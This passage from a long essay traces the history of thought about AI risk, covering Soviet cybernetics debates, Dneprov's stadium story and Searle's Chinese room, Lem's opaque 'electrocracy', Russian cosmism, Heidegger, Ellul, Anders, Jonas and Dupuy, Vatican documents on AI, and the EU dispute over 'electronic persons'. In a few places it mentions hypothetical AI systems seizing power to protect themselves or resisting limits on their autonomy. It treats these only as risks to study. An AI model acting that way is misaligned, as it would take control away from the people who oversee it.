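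His satire "The Mystery of the Black Box" (1968) comes closer to a warning than his arguments do. An inventor named Adam Adamich builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear every sound on the planet. There are no sounds in outer space, so it has nothing left to learn, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines set up a Black Box to swallow such contradictions. Finally, they accuse Adam Adamich of thinking too much, cut off his head and replace it with a memory device.

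Ilyenkov aimed the story at Soviet technocrats who wanted to replace philosophy with calculation. But the ear's trouble comes from a badly chosen goal, as in Wiener's bottle factory, and the story works just as well if the machines don't think at all. Proving that machines cannot think would therefore not show that they are safe.

### Dneprov's stadium and Searle's room

Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist and former military intelligence officer. In his story *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians gather in Lenin Stadium in Moscow. Professor Zarubin arranges them in numbered rows and gives them rules for adding binary numbers, cutting off digits and passing the results to a neighbour. They do this for hours in the heat without knowing why. A bored student from Saratov leaves before the end.

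The next day, Zarubin tells them that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. They had been acting as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgian delegation stored the program, the Ukrainians had the grammar and the Russians had the dictionary. The sentence came out as "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator suspects the student from Saratov made the mistake. Zarubin says machines cannot think, since nobody understood anything during the translation.

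The story resembles the Chinese room, one of the best-known arguments in English-language philosophy of mind, which the American philosopher John Searle published nineteen years later. In Searle's own summary, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions, and answers written questions by following the book.

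| | Dneprov's stadium | Searle's room |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the program | 1,400 people, each doing the job of a component | One man, who does all the work |
| Task | Translating a Portuguese sentence into Russian | Answering questions in Chinese |
| What they know | Not even that they are translating | That he is matching symbols, but not their meaning |
| Result | One garbled word | As good as a native speaker's answers |
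| Conclusion | Thinking belongs only to living matter | Running a program is not enough for understanding |

One of Dneprov's own characters points out a gap in his argument. Anton Golovin, whom the narrator calls a cybernetics nut, objects that the delegates were acting as single neurons. Nobody believes that a single neuron has thoughts, he says, but many neurons together produce them. Zarubin retorts that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts", and Golovin sits down.

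He should have stayed standing, because Zarubin's argument needs the premise that a whole can think only if some of its parts do, and every human brain is a counterexample. Kolmogorov's theses include the opposite claim, that a system of very many elements, each doing simple arithmetic, can acquire new properties. Zarubin's conclusion is intuitive, since it is very hard to believe that a crowd passing numbers around understood Portuguese. But it is also hard to believe that a mass of cells understands Russian, and the brains of Russian speakers do.

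Searle's version avoids this gap because one man carries out the whole program. Critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the system of man, book and boxes understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A delegate in Dneprov's story who memorised the whole program and ran it alone would no longer be a component.

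Searle's reply strengthens his argument but does not settle the matter. The man can honestly report that he does not understand Chinese, yet the program he runs might produce a second mind in his head that does, without his noticing. This sounds fantastic, but so does memorising a program good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker. Anyone who rejects the second mind needs a reason other than the claim that programs cannot produce minds, because that claim is what is in dispute.

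The two authors also draw different conclusions. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, holds that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of the brain, which leaves open what it might be made of. Zarubin concludes that thought is a higher form of motion of living matter, a Soviet Marxist claim that the game does nothing to prove.

There is no sign that Searle knew the story. A 2021 conference paper, *John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor, a Short Story "The Game"*, describes Dneprov's argument as largely unknown. Russian philosophers rediscovered it only when one of them recalled the plot in an interview but could not remember the author. Both men were reacting to Turing, so their thought experiments are best described as parallel responses to the same debate. Zarubin tells the delegates that, according to Turing, one must become a machine to find out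 whether machines think. Turing had mentioned this as the extreme position of his opponents, so the plot rests on a misreading.

Even if either argument succeeded, the stadium would still have produced a translation. If Zarubin had given the delegates the figures for aiming a missile instead, the missile would have been just as dangerous even though they didn't know what they were calculating.

### Lem and government by black box

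Lem gave more careful thought than anyone else in the Soviet bloc to machines that surpass people. He had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in Kraków in the late 1940s, so his starting point was American. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964) he tried to work out where technology might lead in the very long run. The introduction to the English edition lists among the book's questions whether people control technology or technology controls them.

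One chapter, on what he called intellectronics, takes up the intelligence amplifier, an idea of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Just as a crane lifts more than its operator could, an amplifier would solve problems too hard for its builders. The builders could not write out the solution method in advance, because if they knew it, they would not need the machine. They would have to grow or train a device that gives the right results by a method they don't know.

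Engineers call such a device a black box. Lem pointed out that people already rely on one, since nobody can state the algorithm by which they walk or recognise a face. He saw no danger in that as long as other people can check the results. A black box that regulates a whole society raises different concerns, which he discussed under the heading of "electrocracy", or rule by electronic machines.

He dismissed the idea of a plot by robots. The regulator would be keeping society stable, as intended, but might do so through small measures whose combined purpose no human could trace. If something went badly wrong, people could not tell whether the regulator had made a mistake or had accepted a loss now to prevent a greater one later, so both overruling it and obeying it would be risky. Glushkov's planning network would have raised the same problem if it had worked well enough for ministers to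 depend on it.

This is a clear early description of passive loss of control. Wiener had worried about machines' speed. Lem added that even a slow machine could escape control if humans could not understand its reasons, and this idea seems to be his own.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, completed in 1981, the American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan strategy. The fourteenth, neither hostile nor obedient, loses interest in war, lectures scientists on the shortcomings of the human species and then falls silent for good.

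### The cosmists

Some Russians had looked forward to humanity's successors long before computers existed. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all its ancestors by scientific means and settle them on other planets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the schoolteacher who worked out the theory of rocket flight, expected people to spread through space and develop into perfect beings. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky held that human thought had become a geological force and was turning the biosphere into a noosphere, or sphere of mind. He took the word from Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, two Frenchmen who had drawn on his lectures in Paris.

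None of them wrote about thinking machines, but they are relevant because they saw present-day humanity as a stage to be left behind, and mostly welcomed the prospect. Tsiolkovsky also wanted advanced beings to painlessly end imperfect forms of life in order to abolish suffering. For those forms of life, this would be hard to distinguish from the catastrophe Bostrom warns about.

Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist, connected such hopes with cybernetics. His book *The Phenomenon of Science* came out in New York in 1977, the year he emigrated as a dissident. Its central idea is the metasystem transition, in which a system S is copied many times, possibly with variations, and a mechanism C is added to control the copies. The copies and C together form a higher-level system S′, which can go through the same process.

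Turchin saw the history of life as a series of these transitions. Control of movement produced simple responses to stimuli, control of those responses produced reflexes, and control of reflexes produced learning by association. Control of association produced human thought, and control of thought produced culture. He expected human beings to be the copies in a later transition, joined through direct links between their nervous systems, and he wanted them to remain free within the larger whole.

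The scheme sorts past events neatly but gives no way to predict when the next transition will come or what will take part in it. It also doesn't guarantee the freedom Turchin hoped for, because if C were an AI system, the same diagram would describe people under a machine's control.

In 2011 the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative, which set a timetable for achieving the old hope of immortality. It promised thought-controlled robot bodies by 2020, a human brain living inside such a body by 2025, a personality transferred to an artificial brain by 2035, and hologram-like bodies by 2045. The 2025 deadline has passed, and no one has moved a living human brain into a robot.

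Admirers present all this as a single tradition, Russian cosmism, running from Fedorov to the space programme and on to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings radically through technology. The German historian Michael Hagemeister disputes this, arguing that the label came into use only in the 1970s and that later writers applied it to very different thinkers, partly to give Russia a grand philosophy of its own. Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian who wanted to resurrect the dead. Tsiolkovsky believed that atoms have feelings and never really die, so he had little need of resurrection. Vernadsky, a geochemist, wanted to keep mysticism out of his science.

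Defenders of the tradition can point to real links. Tsiolkovsky studied as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked, and Fedorov helped him. In the early 1920s, a group called the Biocosmists demanded immortality and freedom to travel in space as basic rights. These links show that some of the ideas circulated, but not that there was a continuous school, and Fedorov may have helped Tsiolkovsky without converting him to his views. Hagemeister has the better case on the name and the supposed unity. Still, later enthusiasts didn't invent everything, since Fedorov had followers long before anyone called them cosmists.

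### Russian debate today

Alexey Turchin, a Moscow researcher who shares Valentin Turchin's surname, has written on how technology might resurrect the dead, which was Fedorov's project, and has also compiled long catalogues of the ways humanity could die out. He and the American engineer David Denkenberger classified catastrophic risks from AI by how capable the system is. A narrow program might help someone make a biological weapon or shut down vital infrastructure. A system slightly above human level might seize power to protect itself from rivals. A far more advanced one might destroy people because of a flaw in its goals.

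Such a catalogue is useful because it includes disasters that need no superintelligence, which readers of Bostrom can easily overlook, but its length makes it hard to tell which entries are likely. The vocabulary comes largely from the English-language debate, which Turchin also helped to bring into Russian, so his work is mainly an example of ideas spreading from that debate.

Academic philosophers in Russia are still arguing about Kolmogorov's question. Koryakin (2025), in a paper from Perm on the essence of computer technology (*Проблема сущности компьютерной техники как проявления понимания и развития человека*), examines the dispute over whether a machine could both think and labour. He traces the disagreement to the abstractions and kinds of logic that each side uses. The pairing of thought with labour is Marxist and would have been familiar to Kolman and Ilyenkov.

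In Moscow, Oleynikov's *О трудной проблеме сознания* (On the Hard Problem of Consciousness, 2025) tests social and natural-scientific accounts of consciousness against attempts to reproduce it in computers. The disagreement between Ilyenkov and Kolmogorov was also largely between social and natural-scientific accounts. Neither paper is mainly about loss of control, and two papers are too few to show how widely Russian philosophers worry about it.

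## German and French philosophy of technology as a source of AI risk thought, 1954 to today

In 1954, while Soviet writers were still condemning cybernetics, Martin Heidegger in Germany and Jacques Ellul in France each published an account of technology as a whole. Both argued that people had already lost control of it, even though no machine had a mind or aims. Neither was much interested in whether machines can think.

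### Technology that nobody steers

In "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger described technology as a way of seeing, while most people regard it as a collection of tools, good or bad depending on who uses them. He named this way of seeing enframing (*Gestell*). People who see the world this way treat everything as stock waiting for use, or "standing reserve". An old windmill turns when the wind blows but stores no energy, whereas engineers who build a power station on the Rhine treat the river as a supply of water pressure. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (Berdinesen, 2023) explains that human beings become part of the standing reserve too. Heidegger's example was a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not.

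Heidegger therefore feared lethal machines less than the possibility that people would forget there is any other way to see things. He also observed that the more technology threatens to slip out of control, the more urgently people want to master it, and he considered that wish part of the same attitude. A reliable off switch for AI would still be useful against a runaway machine, but by his reasoning it would leave the real danger untouched. He offered almost no practical advice. In a 1966 interview with *Der Spiegel*, he said that cybernetics had taken the place of philosophy and that only a god could still save us.

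Ellul, a law professor and lay theologian, wrote about "technique", by which he meant every method people adopt because it is the most efficient, including filing systems and advertising as well as engines. He thought technique augments itself. If one firm adopts a faster method, its competitors have to follow or close, so nobody really chooses it. The method then causes problems, such as pollution, which people treat with another technique. Ellul concluded that technical progress is irreversible, and that it grows geometrically because each new method can combine with many older ones.

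This is a good description of a race between AI companies that would all prefer to go slower, but it is too strong as a law of history. Airlines gave up supersonic flight, dozens of countries ban human cloning, and the Soviet leadership refused to pay for Glushkov's network.

### Anders: making more than we can imagine

Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, both Jewish, had studied under Heidegger and left Germany in 1933, the year he joined the Nazi Party. They worried far more than he did about actual disasters.

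Anders published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of Man) in 1956, with Hiroshima in mind. His main idea is that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. He contrasted this with utopians, who imagine a world they cannot build. A person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but feels almost nothing at the thought of a hundred thousand. The people who make an atomic bomb may therefore be perfectly decent, because they cannot imagine its effects well enough for their conscience to react.

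Anders also described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside machines that work better than they do. He illustrated it with a story about General MacArthur, who wanted to widen the Korean War. According to Anders, the American authorities took the decision away from MacArthur and gave it to an "electric brain". The story is probably a legend, but it shows that Anders was worrying about governments letting computers make decisions about war eight years before Lem published his chapter on government by black box.

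### Jonas: the bad prognosis comes first

Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979, and it appeared in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1984. He argued that older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because people could do little to affect anyone else, but that modern technology affects people who will live centuries from now. His imperative is to act only in ways whose effects are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth.

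Since nobody can predict effects that far ahead, he added a rule for doubtful cases. When humanity itself may be at stake, the bad prognosis outweighs the good one. He gave three reasons:

- Evolution proceeds by small steps, so its mistakes are small. Technology takes a few enormous steps and gives up what Jonas, in a passage quoted by TheCollector, called "the vital advantages of nature's 'playing safe'".
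- Technical developments gather momentum, so correcting them becomes harder with time.
- Humanity is an inheritance, and no generation has the right to gamble with it. People may stake everything to avert the worst evil, but never to gain an improvement.

Suppose a government can switch on an AI system that designs medicines. The system has a 99.9% chance of saving 20 million lives and a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people.

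- Expected lives saved: 0.999 × 20 million = 19.98 million
- Expected lives lost: 0.001 × 8,000 million = 8 million

The expected gain is almost 12 million lives, so someone who maximises expected value would switch the system on. They would do so at any chance of disaster below 20/8,020, or about 0.25%. Jonas would refuse, even at a tenth of the risk, because the government would be staking everyone's existence on an improvement.

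If the calculation also counts future people, say 100 billion of them, the expected loss rises to 0.001 × 108 billion = 108 million lives, and both methods give the same answer. Bostrom usually reaches his conclusions about extinction this way. Jonas doesn't need to count future people, because he holds that the first duty is to ensure that humanity exists. His conclusion doesn't depend on a guess about how many people will live in the future, but it does depend on accepting that duty.

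### Paralysis and tyranny

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against rules of this kind in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. Banning a pesticide may bring back malaria, and delaying a drug can kill patients who needed it. In his view, people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

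Suppose that, in the same example, humanity also faces a 0.3% chance of extinction from a pandemic, which the AI system would certainly prevent unless it caused extinction itself. Switching the system on and leaving it off then both have a bad prognosis. Jonas can reply that his rule allows people to stake everything to avert the worst evil, so the government may switch the system on. But that requires comparing the system's 0.1% risk with the pandemic's 0.3% risk, and his rule was supposed to make such calculations unnecessary.

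Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes that nobody can assign probabilities to, so he and Jonas are closer than they seem. If I were a follower of Jonas, I would be more troubled by the lack of any threshold.

 Anyone can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any invention, and Jonas gave no precise test for which prophecies of doom deserve a hearing.

Someone also has to enforce the rule, and Jonas doubted that voters would make sacrifices for people not yet born. He considered the advantages of a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny, and even of a noble lie, and critics have accused him of authoritarianism ever since. His defenders answer that he described tyranny to frighten people into changing voluntarily while they still could. He believed that people discover what they value by imagining its loss, an idea he called the heuristics of fear.

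This account of his motives is plausible, but it doesn't refute the argument, since a tyrant would still seem to be the solution if voters refused to change. A better reply is that tyrants are seldom well informed. Soviet ministries had every power Jonas could have wanted and still could not get reliable figures from their own factories. Bostrom faced the same political problem in 2019, when he considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against weapons that anyone could make.

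### Precaution in German and European law

The precautionary principle (*Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, "provision for the future") allows governments to act against a serious danger before the science is certain. It predates Jonas's book, though scholars often credit him with its theoretical foundation. West Germany's clean-air law of 1974, passed five years before the book appeared, already required the operators of industrial plants to take such precautions. Jonas had published some of his ideas in an English essay in 1973, but there is no sign that the legislators used it. More probably, his bestseller gave Germans a philosophical justification for a policy they already had.

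The precautionary principle spread from German law to the North Sea conferences of the 1980s, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it part of European environmental policy. It also became milder. In 2000 the European Commission asked for precautions in proportion to the danger, chosen after examining costs and benefits. Jonas would not have weighed benefits against the survival of humanity. The EU's AI Act, which grades systems by risk, is much closer to the Commission's approach than to his.

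### Dupuy's fixed future

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that precaution didn't address the main problem, which was that people already know enough about many coming disasters but don't believe what they know. He set out his alternative, "enlightened doomsaying", in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). Delannoy, who reviewed the French edition, traces its starting point to the social critic Ivan Illich and reports that Dupuy found the precautionary principle nearly self-contradictory.

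Dupuy blames the ordinary picture of time, in which the future branches and disaster lies on only one branch, for making it easy to assume we will take another. He proposes that people think in "projected time", where the future is fixed and the catastrophe is part of it. They would look back from that future, ask what they could have done, and act accordingly. The review *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'* quotes his paradoxical aim of predicting catastrophes "so that they will not come true".

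The biblical prophet Jonah fled when God told him to announce the destruction of Nineveh, because he expected the people to repent and make his prophecy false. To avoid this problem, Dupuy needs a forecast that remains true after people have reacted to it.

An invented example illustrates such a forecast. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 50% if nobody expects it, and each percentage point of expected risk makes people careful enough to cut the real risk by nine points. If experts forecast certain disaster, people take every precaution and the forecast is wrong. If experts forecast no risk, people take no precautions and the risk is 50%. A forecast of *q*% is accurate only if *q* = 50 − 9*q*, so the only accurate forecast is 5%.

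Dupuy's solution has the same form. The catastrophe stays in the fixed future with a very small weight, which he refuses to call a probability, and people's fear of the catastrophe prevents it unless there is an accident. He took nuclear deterrence as his model. But the example works with ordinary probabilities, so the new theory of time seems unnecessary. Its value is mainly psychological, and even that is uncertain, because people who believe a disaster is inevitable may give up.

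Dupuy, also a historian of cybernetics, came closer to the present AI debate than the others. In the 2000s he warned that engineers would lose control of their creations on purpose, because they wanted to build things that could surprise them. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he adds that a growing sense of responsibility may increase the arrogance that caused the danger. This warning applies to anyone who builds a dangerous technology in order to make sure it is safe.

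### From Guardini to the Vatican

Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest, argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that people had gained enormous power without learning to control their use of it. According to de Gaal (2019), the future Pope Francis planned to write a doctoral thesis on Guardini near Frankfurt but never finished it, and his encyclical *Laudato si'* mentions Guardini six times. In the encyclical, Pope Francis (2015) criticised the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of expecting truth and goodness to follow automatically from technological and economic power. Francis also wrote that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well", a remark that Eureka Street traces to Guardini.

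*Laudato si'* is about the environment. In January 2025 two Vatican departments applied the same thought to AI in a note, *Antiqua et nova* (Vatican, 2025). *Antiqua et nova* repeats Francis's call for responsibility, values and conscience to grow along with power. The footnote cites both *Laudato si'* and Guardini's 1950 book, so the link from Guardini to a text about AI is documented.

Not all of the note's ideas come from Guardini. The note acknowledges that people's ability to control AI may diminish as systems learn more independently. It also mentions "existential risk", but attributes the concern to "some AI researchers" and treats misuse by malicious people as more pressing. The term evidently came from the English-language debate, while Guardini supplied an explanation of why humanity handles power badly. The footnotes cite Heidegger only on language and do not cite Jonas, Ellul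 or Anders.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, and compared the AI race to the Tower of Babel, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Church leaders and Silicon Valley executives had by then been meeting for nearly a decade. Given this contact, shared concerns in a recent Vatican text are weak evidence that the Vatican reached them independently.

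### Yuk Hui: many technologies

In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), the Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui, who trained as a computer engineer, disputes the view, implicit in Heidegger and Ellul, that technology is a single thing with a single destiny. He argues that Heidegger took his idea of technology from the Greeks and wrongly treated it as universal. All peoples make tools, but they do so within their own understanding of the cosmos and of right conduct, a combination Hui calls a cosmotechnics.

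Hui's Chinese example is the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, whose knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he cuts through the gaps between the joints. The butcher's skill lies in following the *dao*, or way, of the ox, and the knife matters only as part of that skill. If Hui is right, the future Heidegger feared is one of several possible futures.

An obvious objection to Hui is that Chinese and American companies now train language models by much the same methods. Hui can reply that this similarity is what he objects to, since China adopted Western technology under military pressure after the Opium Wars. But he still has to show what a different cosmotechnics would change in the design of an AI system, because Wiener's bottle factory could go bankrupt as easily under a Daoist owner as under an American one.

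### Who in the AI debate cites them?

Heidegger had the most direct influence on AI, but it concerned what machines could do rather than whether people could control them. From the 1960s, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Heidegger's earlier work to argue that computers could not match human understanding because they have no body and no life in the world. Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most admired early language programs, later drew on Heidegger to criticise his own field.

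Ellul's ideas reached the AI risk debate through Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who admired them. Kaczynski wrote in a 1995 manifesto that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they would have to accept all the machines' decisions. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage at length in a 2000 *Wired* article that brought the dangers of advanced technology to a wide audience. The idea of a slow drift that nobody chooses owes a good deal to Ellul, though probably few of Joy's readers knew this.

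The evidence suggests that the others were read later. Hecker (2018) found in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* that existential risk researchers believed almost no one else studied their subject, and that they neglected Heidegger, Anders and Hannah Arendt. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that recent years had produced three serious books and one major paper on existential risk. In 2008 the American AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on psychological experiments to explain why people feel so little about enormous numbers of deaths, although Anders had made the point half a century earlier. French-speaking readers mostly used these authors to think about ecology, as Gillouard (2020) does with Jonas and Dupuy in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*. Philosophers and theologians began seriously applying Jonas's ideas to AI only after the extinction statement of 2023.

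Jonas could have applied his rule about the bad prognosis to intelligent machines himself, since the rule holds whether or not anything matters to the machine. In 1953 he published a critique of cybernetics in English. He argued against Wiener and his colleagues that a self-guiding torpedo has no purpose of its own, because it needs nothing and nothing matters to it. Andryushchenko made a similar argument in Moscow in 1960. Having decided that machines cannot have purposes, Jonas looked for the threat to humanity instead in nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the destruction of nature.

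## European roboethics and the dispute over electronic persons, 2004 to today

Roboethics, the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, began among engineers, unlike the earlier critiques of technology by the philosophers Heidegger, Anders and Jonas. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002 and launched the field in January 2004 at a symposium in Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo. Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, recall that the word was then not in any encyclopedia or on Google.

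### The Roadmap

Veruggio wanted roboticists to take up ethics sooner than nuclear physicists, who did so seriously only after Hiroshima. In 2005 EURON, a network of European robotics researchers, paid for a study. It drew on a week of discussion in Genoa and contributions from more than 50 scientists and scholars, and led to the *Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006).

The initiative was Italian but drew on ideas from several countries. Veruggio traces it to an Italian-Japanese workshop in Tokyo in 2001 and a paper on "techno-ethics" by the theologian José María Galván. He chose the name "roboethics" to recall bioethics, and begins his discussion of robots and ethics with the three laws of the American novelist Isaac Asimov. The contributors also endorsed a 2004 Japanese declaration on robots as partners of human beings.

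The EURON Roboethics Roadmap covered eight kinds of robot, from factory arms and toys to robot soldiers. Its chapter on humanoids warned that robots that learn may behave in ways their designers cannot predict. The Roadmap recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy, and that each robot have a serial number and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Most of these concerns and proposals would now count as AI safety.

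The contributors looked only ten years ahead, so they set aside robot consciousness, free will and rights as premature, which was reasonable in 2006. But they mentioned the ambition to build a robot that surpasses human intelligence without considering, in the same chapter, whether such a robot might resist limits on its autonomy. A machine doesn't need consciousness to resist, as Wiener's argument about literal-minded machines had already implied.

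Veruggio (2015) still held that makers are responsible for what their robots do, because robots are tools, unaware of the choices built into them. In his view, only a hypothetical robot with a conscience and real freedom of choice could have responsibilities or rights of its own.

### RoboLaw

Lawyers took up the subject in RoboLaw, a research project that began in 2012. The Sant'Anna School in Pisa, which had helped organise the Sanremo symposium, coordinated it. The project cost €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to The Economist's *Robot jurisprudence*.

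The researchers studied driverless cars, surgical robots, artificial limbs and care robots, but left out drones and military robots. Andrea Bertolini, a member of the project, explained in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) that the choice depended partly on what the team's engineers knew about. It was still a large omission, since the Roadmap had included a chapter on military robots.

Bertolini argued that existing law already applies to robots. If someone invented a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller never came back, he wrote, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors and a judge would have to decide the case. For him, the useful question was whether existing law gives good results. He feared that makers of artificial limbs, who have few customers, would stop making them if they had to pay for every accident. He also noted that American aircraft accidents did not increase after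 Congress shielded manufacturers from some lawsuits. This is weak evidence that liability does little to improve safety, because the law protected manufacturers only from claims about older aircraft, whose design they could no longer change.

The researchers found that none of the countries they studied treated robots as legal persons. RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary* explains that a legislature could give robots this status, but would have to arrange for them to be registered, own property and be represented in court. Bertolini thought the status might suit robot companions. The team presented its guidelines at the European Parliament in September 2014, and the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots the next year.

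### The resolution of 16 February 2017

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the committee's text, beginning with the *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). The final version, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster, the golem and Karel Čapek, whom the members wrongly credited with coining the word "robot".

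In the famous paragraph 59(f), the members asked the Commission to consider a legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was one of six options, alongside forms of insurance and compensation funds, and the members suggested it only for the long run. Three paragraphs earlier, they had written that responsibility must lie with a human, at least for now.

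In Asimov's stories, the laws bind robots, which must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect their own existence, in that order of priority. The members stated that because the laws cannot be converted into machine code, they must be addressed to designers, producers and operators instead. This works for the first law, since one can tell a company not to build a dangerous robot, but it makes little sense for the third, because nobody needs to order a manufacturer to protect its robots.

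The members wrote only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Delvaux's draft had said this could happen within a few decades and warned that it might threaten humanity's control of its own creation, and even the survival of the species. This warning closely resembles the one in Bostrom's book, published two years earlier. The members removed the warning but kept some practical precautions. They wanted humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times, and they asked designers to include kill switches. They also called for black boxes and a register of robots, much as the Roadmap had.

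Sources differ on the vote count. Parcel and Postal Technology International reported 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, while *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the European Parliament's legislative database, gives 451, 138 and 20. By either count, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. The resolution had no legal force, because only the Commission can propose European laws.

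### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, had already argued against making robots legal persons in *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the same European Parliament committee. When she heard that the Commission might take up the idea, she wrote an open letter. Her argument was her own, but she followed the American practice of writing open letters about AI. In an appeal for signatures reproduced by SIDO (2018), she says she modelled hers on one of Elon Musk's.

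Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, counted 156 signatories from 14 countries in April. There were 257 by 8 June, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), written by a legal scholar who had signed. The signatories, who included the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, came from law, robotics, medicine, ethics and industry.

Robotics experts who opposed electronic personhood objected that the proposal rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as quoted in the Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person would fit robots. If robots were persons as humans are, they could claim human rights, which would conflict with the rights of actual humans. If they were persons as companies are, they would need humans to represent and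 direct them, as UP' Magazine reports.

Delvaux replied within days that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the question (Agence Europe, *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human*). She was right about the wording. The objection about human rights is also the weakest in the letter, since companies can be liable for damage even though they cannot marry or vote.

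The Commission did not propose electronic persons in its AI strategy of 25 April 2018, and its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that they were unnecessary. In October 2020 Parliament reversed itself, declaring in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The letter probably helped, but its effect on the Commission may have been small because the Commission had never committed itself to the idea.

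### The liability gap and the analogy with companies

A liability gap exists when a machine injures someone and nobody can be held legally liable. Under the 1985 European directive, a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product, but the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Members of the European Parliament feared that these rules would fail for robots that learn. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that discovers by accident that it can reach things by breaking windows. Its maker didn't program this behavior and its owner didn't teach it, so both may escape blame.

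Critics thought the gap was small or imaginary. *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, another roboticist's comment, published on Robohub, calls personhood the solution to a problem that doesn't exist. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, argued in its reply to an EU consultation that transport and insurance law already contained the necessary principles. Many countries also have strict liability, under which an owner can owe compensation without having done anything wrong, for example when their dog bites someone.

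Supporters of electronic personhood relied on the example of companies, which have no conscience but can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. Veruggio's point that robots lack a conscience therefore doesn't settle whether they could be legal persons. In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), Bertolini argued that lawyers should ask what a rule would achieve rather than what robots really are.

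Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the most damaging reply in a 2017 article, "Of, for, and by the People". They accepted that a legislature could make robots legal persons, but feared that people would use them to avoid liability. A company usually has some money from investors, whereas a robot has only what its maker or owner gives it. A maker could sell a dangerous robot with an almost empty account and leave anyone it injured to sue the robot, which cannot go to prison or feel ashamed.

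Registration and compulsory insurance could prevent this. Under the 2017 resolution, each robot's number in a European register would let anyone look up its fund, who contributed to it and the limits of its liability for damage to property. An insurer would pay even if the fund were empty. But in paragraph 59(c), the members also considered limiting the liability of makers and owners who paid into a fund. It was therefore reasonable to fear that makers would avoid full liability, although the fund could have let them do so without any electronic person.

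### One accident and who pays for it

Suppose a firm uses a delivery robot that has learned to save time by cutting across a cycle lane. The robot hits a cyclist, whose medical care and lost earnings come to €400,000. Under product liability, the maker owes her the whole sum if she proves a defect and nothing if she cannot, though she may still have a claim against the delivery firm.

If the robot were an electronic person with €20,000 in its fund, and the law made it the only defendant, an injured woman could win her case easily but collect only €20,000, even if her losses were greater. Members of the European Parliament did not want compensation reduced merely because a robot had caused the injury, but a right to full compensation is worth little if the defendant cannot pay it. If the robot also had to carry €1 million of insurance, the insurer would pay her in full.

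| Rule | Maker pays | Robot's fund pays | Insurer pays | Cyclist bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability, defect proved | €400,000 | – | – | €0 |
| Product liability, defect not proved | €0 | – | – | €400,000 |
| Electronic person, fund only | €0 | €20,000 | – | €380,000 |
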